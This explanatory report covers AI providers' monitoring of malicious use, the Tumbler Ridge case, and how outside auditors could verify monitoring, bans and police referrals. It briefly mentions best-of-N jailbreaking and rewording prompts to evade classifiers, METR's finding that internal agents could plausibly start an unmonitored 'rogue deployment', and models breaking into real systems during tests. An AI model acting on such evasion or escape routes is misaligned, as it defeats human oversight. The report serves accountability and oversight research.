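The public evidence supports a firm judgment on only some of the steps.

| Step | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the first account | The automated system flagged it in June 2025 | Worked |
| Human review | Staff considered both a violation and a referral | Took place, but outsiders cannot judge its quality |
| Decision on referral | OpenAI found its threshold unmet | Disputed |
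| Ban | OpenAI closed the account | Worked for that account |
| Keeping the user out | She used a second account, which OpenAI found after the attack | Failed |
| Monitoring the second account | OpenAI has not disclosed whether its systems flagged it | Cannot be judged |

OpenAI's system did raise a flag, but outsiders can't tell whether it did so at the first worrying message or much later, because OpenAI has not published the conversations.

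The largest gap is in the last row of the table. In September 2026, the American magazine Mother Jones published the first public account of what both ChatGPT accounts contained. Its reporter, Mark Follman, had reviewed what he called "significant portions" of the shooter's history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarizes the findings. The accounts contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, and graphic images the user uploaded. ChatGPT refused some requests but answered others. On the day of the attack, the user asked about the timing of past school shootings.

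Follman also reported that the user told ChatGPT, on the second account, what had happened to the first. If so, OpenAI's systems had processed a statement that a banned user had returned. Follman asked the company whether it ever flagged the second account and, if it did, what it did next. OpenAI declined to answer any of his questions about this reporting. Follman saw only part of the record, so his reporting may be incomplete, but it is the closest the public has to direct evidence.

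An answer to his question would show which of two different failures occurred. If the classifiers never flagged the second account, OpenAI needs better detection or a lower threshold for raising flags. If they did flag it, either someone mishandled the flag or nobody reached it in the queue in time. Better detection would not fix either of those problems, and might make the queue longer.

It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. British Columbia says in its court filing that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented it. That is possible, but it depends on how officers would have responded to a report of violent conversations in June 2025, eight months before the attack. OpenAI's lawyers argue that the case also involves local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. They have an interest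 in spreading the responsibility, but they are right that a referral only helps if someone acts on it.

### How high should the threshold be?

O'Leary gave privacy as the main reason for caution about referrals. Hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, and she wrote that the company tries to identify warning signs of serious violence while protecting the vast majority who use them responsibly. Privacy is a serious concern because people tell chatbots things they might not tell another person, and many who describe violent thoughts never prepare to act on them.

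Mistaken referrals can also do harm. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a company takes fiction, a joke or emotional venting for a threat, police may investigate an innocent person. Other users may then say less, even when they need help. The evidence for this second effect comes from government surveillance. After Edward Snowden's revelations about US intelligence agencies, people viewed fewer Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects and made fewer searches that they thought might attract official attention. Chatbot users may react differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be less cautious.

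Too many weak reports can also make the police less effective. Cheon and colleagues cite a study of the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material. The study found that reports had quality problems and that law enforcement received more of them than it could handle.

An invented example shows how steep the trade-off can be. Suppose that a provider's reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year whose users talk about violence, and that 10 of these users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the provider refers 100 accounts to the police, including 4 of the 10 attackers. Under a looser rule, it refers 2,000 accounts, including 8 of the 10. The looser rule refers four more attackers, but also 1,896 more people who would have harmed nobody, or 474 for each additional attacker. Some people would accept those extra referrals to prevent a school shooting, while others would point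 out that a visit from armed officers can be dangerous. Settling the argument for any actual provider would require figures that only the provider could supply, starting with the number of cases its reviewers considered and declined to refer.

The argument for referring more cases is still strong. A ban protects the provider's service but not the people the user may want to hurt, and the user can keep planning elsewhere. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI may have had a warning that no one else had. Altman apologized to the town in April 2026. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The B.C. government (2026) has asked the federal government for Canada-wide standards with clear thresholds for reporting.

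Cheon and colleagues propose a middle course in which a company would normally refer a user only when the danger is serious and imminent and the target identifiable. It could make an exception if the conversation shows concrete preparation, such as obtaining a weapon, and a human reviewer has confirmed that the user intends to attack and has a realistic chance of doing so. The company would publish the conditions for this exception in advance. OpenAI has not released the June 2025 conversations, so it is impossible to tell from public evidence whether they would have met these conditions.

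A case in Florida shows the opposite risk. In September 2026, a woman wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. The messages named a target and a weapon, so many reviewers would probably have made the same decision. But a referral is meant to prevent harm, and here the conversation itself became the basis for a criminal charge. Cheon and colleagues argue that using a conversation this way needs its own justification and a separate review by a court.

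### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already changed its referral criteria when O'Leary wrote to Solomon. She said the company had begun working with outside experts "several months ago" and had adopted its current, more flexible test, which a user can meet without naming a target, method and time. She wrote that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

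That statement is hard to test. Everyone now knows what the user later did, and a reviewer who knows the outcome will find the warning signs more obvious. The statement would be more convincing if reviewers who did not recognize the case had picked it out from similar files.

If the looser criteria were in force before February 10, OpenAI evidently did not apply them to all the accounts it had already closed, because it says the June 2025 case would have met them. The criteria may also have been in force while the second account was active, which makes it more important to know whether any reviewer saw that account. OpenAI has since promised to review earlier flagged cases, but no outside body has publicly confirmed that it has done so or how many of those cases it then referred to the police.

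O'Leary made several other commitments, some easier for outsiders to check than others. The RCMP could confirm that OpenAI has set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police. Users in Canada could see whether ChatGPT directs people in distress to local helplines. OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence, but O'Leary's letter includes no figures for measuring improvement.

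### What six companies publish about referrals

OpenAI's rules are the most specific among the large American providers. In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues compared 27 public documents from six companies with conditions for a justified referral, such as serious harm, imminence, an identifiable target, human review and advance notice to users. They drew most of these conditions from US rules on when therapists, health services and communications companies may disclose confidential information to prevent harm. The law generally permits such disclosures in an emergency but does not require them, so differences between the companies largely reflect their own choices.

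| Company | Published grounds for disclosure without a request | Stated basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Review by trained staff |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | Good-faith belief |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its employees or customers | Belief |
| Meta | Emergencies, fraud, protection of rights and property, and other situations | Good-faith belief |
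| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Good-faith belief |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property and personal safety | Not stated |

OpenAI was the only company to limit police referrals to cases of imminent physical danger. It was also the only one to state that people make the decision, and the only one to describe the whole process from detection to referral. Google and xAI reserved only a general right to disclose information, without naming the police as a recipient.

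This favorable result for OpenAI depends on which of its documents takes precedence. The narrow criteria come from the safety notice it published in April 2026, but its privacy policy, updated in September, still allows it to share information with governments to protect its rights and property, among other purposes. OpenAI does not state which document governs referrals. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the safety notice. If the privacy policy takes precedence, none of the six companies limits referrals to threats to life or physical safety.

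Whichever reading is correct, no company requires that the target of a threat be identifiable, and none discloses which facts lead to a referral. None promises to tell users afterward that it has reported them, although five of the six have a policy of notifying users when a government asks for their data. Unlike users who lose their accounts, people whom a provider has reported may never find out unless the police contact them, so the provider may never learn that it was mistaken.

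The study has limitations. The three evaluators were all among its authors. They all agreed on 41 of 48 judgments, and disagreed mostly about severity, advance notice and how much information the companies hand over. They also examined only published documents, and a company may keep detailed criteria private because it might reasonably fear that dangerous users would learn what to avoid saying. Cheon and colleagues answer that a company can publish the kinds of facts that count without revealing how its software detects them.

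They also conclude that the Tumbler Ridge case depended on where OpenAI set its threshold for referral, not on whether it could find such conversations. That is a fair reading of what happened with the first account, but it doesn't cover the second account, which OpenAI failed to connect with a user it had already banned for violent content.

### The outside scrutiny so far

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team in February 2026, and Solomon met Altman in March. The government then said Solomon would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body, to examine the company's model and advise his office. On April 10, Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). "We will get accountability," he promised. No report had appeared by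 early December. The institute may have advised the minister privately, which could still help the government, but the public has learned nothing from the examination about how OpenAI's referrals work.

Court cases may eventually reveal more. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people who were present at the shooting, including students, filed 30 new complaints against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on September 2. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying the company had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

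No court has tested the province's allegations. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province asked OpenAI for the shooter's conversations and the company refused. In its reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI expressed sympathy for the victims and said it remained committed to working with governments and the police, but it did not address the claim that its leaders overruled staff.

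OpenAI has asked the US court to dismiss dozens of the other claims, arguing that they belong in Canada. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company argues that the police officers, health providers and school officials who might testify are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California subpoena. This is a reasonable point about evidence of what caused the attack, but California looks like the better place for evidence about OpenAI's own decision, because the company is based there and, according to British Columbia's attorney general, made the decision in the United States.

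Wherever the cases are heard, a judge could order OpenAI to produce the reviewers' notes, and lawyers could question the people who made the decision under oath. That would probably establish whether anyone overruled the reviewers. But the inquiry would concern one user and would happen only because people had died. It would not show how OpenAI handled other accounts its reviewers considered referring that year.

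The institute's access to protocols has a different limitation, which is that reading a protocol doesn't show whether it works in practice. A reader can judge whether its criteria are sensible and whether it gives the right people the authority to act, which auditors would call its design. In 2025, a reader would have learned that OpenAI had a threshold for referrals and a system for recognizing banned users who return, but not that the user was still on ChatGPT with a second account.

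To test whether OpenAI follows its new protocol, the institute would have to sample the accounts the company has flagged since the change, including those it decided not to refer. It would then have to read the conversations, the reviewers' notes and the record of who made each decision, and check whether the users had come back.

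## Why has no one independent verified it yet?

No independent body is known to have sampled flagged accounts at a large AI provider and checked what the company did about them. Providers have said little about why, so the likely reasons come from researchers and from what the companies say when they withhold other information. A few would stop any verifier, at least for part of a service, but most would only make the work slower, more expensive or less complete.

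### Models are easier to test

Outsiders can test a model's capabilities with much the same access a customer has, even before release. They write tasks, run them, score the answers, and repeat the test on the next version without seeing any user's conversations. They can't test monitoring this way, because before release there are no malicious users to catch, and after release the evidence is live traffic, flags and staff decisions, which the provider holds.

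Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments of leading AI companies as of December 2025. Most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and they focused on capabilities and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception. They rarely assessed "platform-level controls", which include account monitoring.

Model testing has its own difficulties. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that when researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking, the models were somewhat more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, and testers can rerun such an experiment, which they can't do with past bans.

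Providers have also given outsiders deeper access mainly to study models. METR studied internal models at four large providers and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. This was a sensible use of scarce time. It also shows that these providers have already let outsiders study some of their most sensitive systems, so a general refusal of access can't explain why nobody has verified their monitoring.

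### What providers have offered

Providers' proposals for outside review also concentrate on models and risk documents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on every leading developer to have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of its evaluations and risk reports. An evaluator could do that without examining any records of banned accounts. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Their main task would be to confirm that the companies were slowing the development of more capable models. Anthropic is also giving a METR team "employee-like access" to evaluate the safety of its systems, and is in early discussions with several other organizations.

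Some offers are vaguer. One company says in its safety framework that it may give vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues still gave the framework 0% for outside verification of safeguards against misuse, because the company didn't mention those safeguards in its offer.

Providers accept outside checks in other areas. OpenAI tells business customers that independent auditors validate the testing and monitoring that protect their data. Anthropic seeks accredited certification of its risk framework but describes testing of its usage-policy areas as work for its own Safeguards team. Banks and hospitals that buy software insist on proof that their data are safe, but they have less reason to ask whether the provider catches fraudsters among its other customers. The assessments OpenAI announced in November, which include its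 monitoring systems, are the closest a provider has come to inviting outside checks of how it catches misuse.

### Privacy and secrecy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a verifier would see some of this. European data-protection law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and limits the sharing to what is necessary. It doesn't prohibit outside review, and it doesn't cover data that are truly anonymous.

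In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic tested how much outsiders can learn from anonymous data. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each chose questions to ask about some 250,000 conversations. Claude read the conversations, and the researchers received only grouped summaries and counts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* says these are probably the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Some of the summaries revealed violations of Anthropic's rules. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

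Summaries can show what kinds of misuse occur, but a verifier has to read the file to judge whether a particular ban was right. The pilot also excluded business customers. The provider's own reviewers already read flagged conversations, so a verifier who read a few hundred of them under the same rules would add little privacy exposure. Privacy therefore makes verification harder and prevents anyone from publishing the raw evidence, but it doesn't rule out verification.

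Providers also reasonably worry that revealing how they detect misuse would help offenders. The Russian group in Anthropic's September threat report rebuilt its malware until security products no longer recognized it. A fraudster who knew a classifier's threshold could similarly reword prompts until the classifier no longer flagged them. In the research pilot, Anthropic shared the vast majority of summaries that described misuse and withheld only those that described how users had evaded its safeguards. The risk of helping offenders is a good reason to keep such details from the public, but a weak reason to keep them from a verifier. Each additional person who knows the details could leak them, but companies already accept that risk when they hire penetration testers to try to break into their computer systems.

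Commercial secrecy affected METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating more than it affected the pilot on usage. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the study, while in the pilot it withheld 1.8% to 3.3% of the summaries it reviewed for each group. The two exercises differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that evidence about users is less commercially sensitive than evidence about how a company improves its models.

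The provider would still decide what to remove. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company has "already lost the game in terms of safety" if it reserves the right to redact in its first proposal. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable, but Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question".

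One case gives some support to the skeptics, because it shows that secrecy can leave the public with a report that has little detail even when the verifier has seen everything. Anthropic had one of its own models compare a draft of its August 2026 risk report with internal records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model's review criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an important incident that it could have described in abstract terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

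### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

For some business customers, a verifier would find little or nothing to examine, because the provider holds no readable copies of their conversations. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, each customer can choose whether to store its own data, hold the encryption keys, and rely entirely on automated review, so what a verifier could see would vary by customer. Until these safeguards were ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, so there is no stored history for those customers from those months.

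The 30-day storage period also makes it hard to check which attacks the monitoring misses. For example, Anthropic hopes to catch "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker tries the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings, expecting one of them to work. If the software misses such an attack, the record of it is normally deleted within a month. A verifier who arrived three months later could examine only the attacks that the monitoring had caught.

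Zero data retention blocks verification of part of the service unless customers open their own records to a verifier, which would mean negotiating with each of them. It isn't available for consumer accounts, such as those in the Tumbler Ridge case, so it doesn't explain why nobody has verified the monitoring of those accounts.

### No agreed standard and no agreed offense

An auditor usually compares a company with a standard. Krywko reports that none exists for a rigorous audit of an AI company, and Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria that were detailed enough. An industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, has issued a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as who the evaluators are, what limits a company puts on their access, and what they may publish. It would help verifiers draw up a contract, but it would not help them decide how many missed offenders are too many.

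Without a standard, no one can rank providers or award a pass, but a verifier could still start by checking a company's own statements. For example, OpenAI promised Canada's AI minister that it would review earlier flagged cases, and a verifier could check its records to see whether it did. METR does something similar when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports and assesses whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions.

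Disagreement about what counts as malicious is harder to resolve. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes a military institution doing gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new abilities. Anthropic found this concerning but didn't know whether anyone intended to make a weapon. Two careful experts could read the same file and disagree about whether the user was malicious. If they disagree often, any estimate of recall will have a wide margin of error.

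Automated labels can make this worse. Anthropic warned the researchers in its pilot that Claude's summaries sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions favored descriptions that clearly named harmful behavior. If a question required Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude would report one each time, however trivial. A verifier who relied on such labels would overcount offenders and might wrongly conclude that the provider had missed most of them.

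The verifier could have several experts judge each file separately against the provider's published policy, and report how often they disagreed. Other checks require no judgment about intent, such as whether a banned user opened a second account or how long a flag waited before someone read it.

### Too few auditors and too much change

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise "that role can't be audited." For malicious-use monitoring, the team would need engineers who understand classifiers, and investigators who know how fraud, terrorism and espionage work and can read the languages involved. Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor given a million documents gets no further than one given nothing.

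Few organizations combine these skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists from other firms and train academic researchers. They also point out that auditors are much smaller than the companies they would assess, and may turn down the riskiest work for fear of a lawsuit that would cost far more than they were paid.

Trust has been a problem for both AI providers and outside evaluators. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarizes a workshop at which OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said there was no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust in which areas. Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an auditor, said auditors lacked protection against retaliation.

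The shortage of reviewers would slow the spread of verification across the industry, but it doesn't explain why not even one provider has had its monitoring verified. As a rough guide, METR's research-acceleration study at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people about eleven weeks, or 28 person-weeks. At that rate, reviewing all nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* each year would take about 250 person-weeks, the work of five or six people. Reviewing malicious-use monitoring would probably take longer because it covers so many kinds of harm, but even five times the effort would require fewer than 30 people.

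AI systems also change faster than auditors can report on them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its strongest models, and by November it was offering some of the same customers a different system, so a report on how monitoring worked in July would have been partly out of date by the end of the year.

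Some failures last long enough that an annual audit could catch them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where hired contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. A verifier who asked for the classifier records from those platforms at any time in that period would have found them missing.

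The lapse involved contractors rather than customers, and it seems to have done little harm. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, its software marked 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62, along with a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered failures of this kind were now more likely.

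Brundage and colleagues recommend checking fast-changing things more often than slow-changing ones. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as who has authority to act, once or twice a year. They would look again after a major release or incident, and use continuous automated checks for things like user behavior. This would cost more than a single visit but keep the findings reasonably current.

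### What a company stands to gain or lose

Incentives are probably the main reason nobody has verified this work, since most of the practical obstacles can be overcome. A provider that passes a check gains some trust, but failing creates a written record that it missed dangerous users, and that record may later appear in court. If an auditor had told OpenAI in 2025 that its system for recognizing banned users was unreliable, the families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting would want that report. In American civil cases, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other.

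Being open about failures can also hurt a company politically. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent the company a letter criticizing it based on its own account. The first incident had gone undetected for about three months, and Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair, but another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to look for failures, or at least not to write them down.

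Companies do sometimes publish their failures voluntarily. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile of Anthropic's societal impacts team, describes how staff searched for misuse that the company's safety classifiers had missed and found a network of bots using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Anthropic improved its detection and published the result to help other companies find their own weaknesses.

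Admitting mistakes can help a company's reputation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the August report moderately improved his opinion of Anthropic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad as those the company admitted. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit can find a problem before it becomes a costly incident, and may support a company's defense in court.

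In these cases, however, Anthropic chose what to investigate and when to publish. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, can request an outside review of the risk report. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not done so for the August report and recommends that it do so next time. As long as verification is voluntary, a provider can avoid an unwelcome finding by not requesting a review.

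### Could verification do harm?

The most serious argument against verification is that it could falsely reassure people. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors before they collapsed in accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Similarly, a verifier might confirm only that a provider follows its ban procedure, and the public might conclude that criminals can't use the product.

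Auditors who work alongside a company's staff may also become reluctant to criticize them. Edwards calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A weak audit can be worse than none, because customers and officials who would have stayed cautious may stop asking questions. Stating clearly what the verifier did not check would help, but many people will hear only that the company passed.

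Smaller providers have reason to worry about cost, because checking a classifier, a review queue and an appeals process takes a lot of work even if the company has few users. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies that aren't building the most advanced models. An exemption would be reasonable, but banned users could then move to services that nobody checks. Lighter checks for small providers would reduce the cost without exempting them entirely.

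Verification could also push providers to ban too many people. If a verifier published only the share of offenders caught, a provider could improve its score by lowering its classifier's threshold. The classifier would then flag many more innocent users, and overworked reviewers would wrongly ban some of them. A verifier can reduce this pressure by also reporting how many innocent users the provider flags and bans.

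Surveillance is harder to guard against, because an auditor needs records and a provider that wants a good result has a reason to keep more of them. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule to improve detection, not to satisfy an auditor, and expected it to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports. If longer storage also earned a better audit, services would look worse for protecting privacy. The police, courts and hackers could try to obtain whatever the provider stored. A verifier can limit this risk by using only records the provider already keeps and reporting the rest of the service as unverified. Some misuse would then go unmeasured, but that is a smaller harm than storing millions of private conversations for an audit.

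## What would verification have to show?

A provider that says "we detect and stop malicious use" is making several claims, because coverage, detection, review and enforcement can each fail separately. These failures leave different evidence, so a verifier first has to split the statement into claims that a particular finding could disprove.

At least one provider has begun to describe its monitoring in terms that outsiders could test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 document on severe risks, includes a "usage monitoring" claim that if a model helps with a harmful task, automated and human monitoring can catch the user before the misuse reaches an unacceptable scale, and within an acceptable time. The claim puts no number on either limit, but OpenAI lists possible tests of it, such as measuring the precision and recall of each review mechanism, comparing the monitoring teams'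 response times with their targets, and having testers try to open accounts without detection. OpenAI offers these only as examples and does not promise to run them. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve. For example, if a usage policy forbids customers to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the institute would require the safeguards to prevent such attacks. Unlike the policy, this requirement is something the provider can fail to meet. The institute also wants developers to name the attackers they are defending against, since safeguards that stop a curious teenager may not stop an intelligence service.

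Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that outside evaluators start by trying to verify or falsify a developer's claims. The paper is about the risk that AI models covertly subvert their developers, but the method suits malicious-use monitoring equally well.

### Eight claims to check separately

The claims below range from detection to appeals and published figures. The last column lists truthful evidence a provider could offer that would not prove the claim.

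| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would refute it | Weaker evidence likely to be on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitoring exists | Logs of classifiers and reviewers working on live traffic throughout the period | Days or weeks without any classifier output | A policy document or a demonstration |
| It covers the products and customers the provider names | A full list of products, matched against classifier logs for each | A product or customer group with traffic but no classifier records | A test of the main chatbot |
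| It catches a stated share of a stated harm | An estimate of recall for that harm, with a margin of error | An estimate clearly below the stated share | Ban totals, selected cases, or recall on a prepared test set |
| Reviewers decide consistently and in time | Independent second reviews of a random sample, and timestamps for every flag | Frequent disagreement, or flags still unread at the deadline | Training materials, or an average review time |
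| Sanctions take effect and last | Login records after each ban, and testers' attempts to return | Banned accounts that still work, or testers who return easily | A count of bans |
| Staff refer serious cases under the written rule | Files on both referred and declined cases | Declined cases that met the rule, or referrals that did not | The rule itself, or the number of referrals |
| The provider seldom punishes innocent users, and they can appeal | A fresh review of randomly chosen bans, and appeal files with reasons | Many wrong bans among users who never appealed, or appeals that nobody read | The share of appeals that succeed |
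| Published figures are accurate | A recount from the original records, using the published definitions | A total that the records do not support, or an undisclosed change of definition | A signed statement from management |

Auditors can easily overestimate how much their work covers. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but wrongly treats it as typical of the whole. In "portfolio blindness", the auditor sees the flagship product but misses riskier versions, such as previews for partners or models adapted for one customer. For example, a verifier who tested only Anthropic's public chatbot could have missed the lapse on its contractor platforms. In "configuration drift", the company relaxes a filter or swaps a classifier after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the service.

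The claim about recall has to name a harm because high overall recall can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 99% of a provider's malicious accounts belong to spammers and 1% to spies, and monitoring catches 95% of the spammers and 5% of the spies. Overall recall is 94%. Estimating these shares is a statistical problem, but a provider can at least state which malicious users it aims to catch and what share of them.

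Agreement between reviewers can be misleading for a similar reason. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 flagged accounts and each finds 50 violations, but only 25 accounts are on both lists. The reviewers agree on 950 of the 1,000 accounts, or 95%, mostly because both dismissed the same false flags. Of the 75 accounts that at least one reviewer considered a violation, they agree on only a third. A verifier should report both figures, since the outcome for the other 50 accounts depends on which reviewer reads them.

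A provider's own records are weak evidence that bans last, because they include only the returning users it recognized. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety arguments, and a provider would make this mistake if it took a low count of returning users as proof that few had returned. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter but had no record that she had come back until her name became public. Testers who get themselves banned and then try to return provide better evidence, although they may be more or less resourceful than real criminals.

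To check referrals, the verifier also needs to see the cases staff decided not to refer, because the referred cases can reveal mistaken reports but not dangerous users whom staff failed to report.

A verifier should give each claim its own verdict and list any claim it could not test. Otherwise, a provider could use the confirmation of an easy claim, such as that monitoring exists, to suggest that a hard one was also confirmed.

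### Testing one control

Auditors call a measure that reduces risk a control. For example, a provider might require staff to review every account flagged for weapons misuse within 24 hours of the flag. An auditor would test the rule's design effectiveness (whether it would work if followed) and its operating effectiveness (whether staff followed it).

To judge the design, the auditor would first check how the provider defines its terms. "Review" could mean that someone opened the file or that someone reached a decision. The 24 hours could run from the user's message, from the classifier's flag, or from when the case enters the reviewers' queue. If the software takes two days to move a flag into the queue, counting from the queue leaves out those two days. The auditor would also ask whether enough reviewers work at night and on weekends, whether anyone receives an alert before a deadline passes,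 and what the user can do in the meantime. A 24-hour wait may be short enough if the user is slowly researching a toxin, but far too long if the user is planning to attack that afternoon.

To test whether detection and review work in practice, the auditor would pull six months of records and start with the classifier's own log, because the reviewers' queue contains only the flags that reached it. If the log lists 3,000 weapons flags and the queue lists 2,940, then 60 flags never reached a reviewer.

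The auditor, not the company, would then choose 100 of the 3,000 flags at random and check the timestamps, notes and outcome of each. If one flag in twenty were late, a sample of this size would include at least one late flag more than 99% of the time. Suppose staff properly reviewed 93 of the sampled flags within 24 hours and four late, while two never reached the queue. For the remaining flag, a reviewer closed a forty-page conversation nine seconds after opening it. The company would count that flag as on time in its statistics, but the auditor should not.

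The auditor would next look for causes. If all four late cases arrived on a Saturday, the fault is in the staffing plan, which is part of the design, and reminding reviewers of the deadline would not fix it. An auditor who checked only a Tuesday would miss the problem, so a test of operating effectiveness has to cover a period of time. Even if every case were handled on time, the result would apply only to flagged accounts.

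### Checking a company against its own policy

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outsider check whether a company follows its safety framework for catastrophic risks. The paper calls this a review instead of an audit because it is voluntary and usually less formal. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

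The reviewer can work in three ways. The reviewer can grade each promise as written, which is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation. The company can translate its promises into specific controls, like the 24-hour rule, and the reviewer can test a random sample of them. Or the company can set a target for how mature each process should be, on a scale from improvised to continually improved, and the reviewer can compare the process with that target. Specific controls are probably best for malicious-use monitoring, because much of the work consists of repeated steps that leave a record.

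The strength of a review depends heavily on what the reviewer may see. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers:

- Structural evidence, such as organization charts and board minutes, shows who is responsible for enforcement.
- Procedural evidence, such as process documents and request tickets, shows that a review queue exists.
- Operational evidence, such as interviews and walkthroughs of a case from start to finish, shows how staff use the queue.
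- Technical evidence, such as system logs and the monitoring tools themselves, lets the reviewer check the company's account against the data.

In this scheme, a "minimalist" review uses only structural evidence, so it would reveal almost nothing about whether anyone reads the flags. A "comprehensive" review uses all four tiers and is repeated every year.

Vague promises are hard to review. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, a promise the company could hardly break. They recommend if-then commitments instead. For example, a provider that says it may refer serious cases to the police could commit to contacting them within a day whenever two reviewers find an imminent threat to life.

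Staff may also behave differently because of the review. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, which they count as a benefit. But work done after the review is announced may be unusually good, so a reviewer should include flags from before the announcement. Employees may also hide problems because they fear retaliation, don't want to lower the company's value, or are unsure what their confidentiality agreements allow. Private interviews and whistleblower protections would make it easier for them to speak.

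A company can pass a compliance review even if the rule it follows is a bad one. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and how the company carries it out are good enough for the risk. For example, if OpenAI's account of its decision in the Tumbler Ridge case is accurate, a compliance reviewer would have concluded that the company followed its referral rule. OpenAI has since replaced that rule with a more flexible one.

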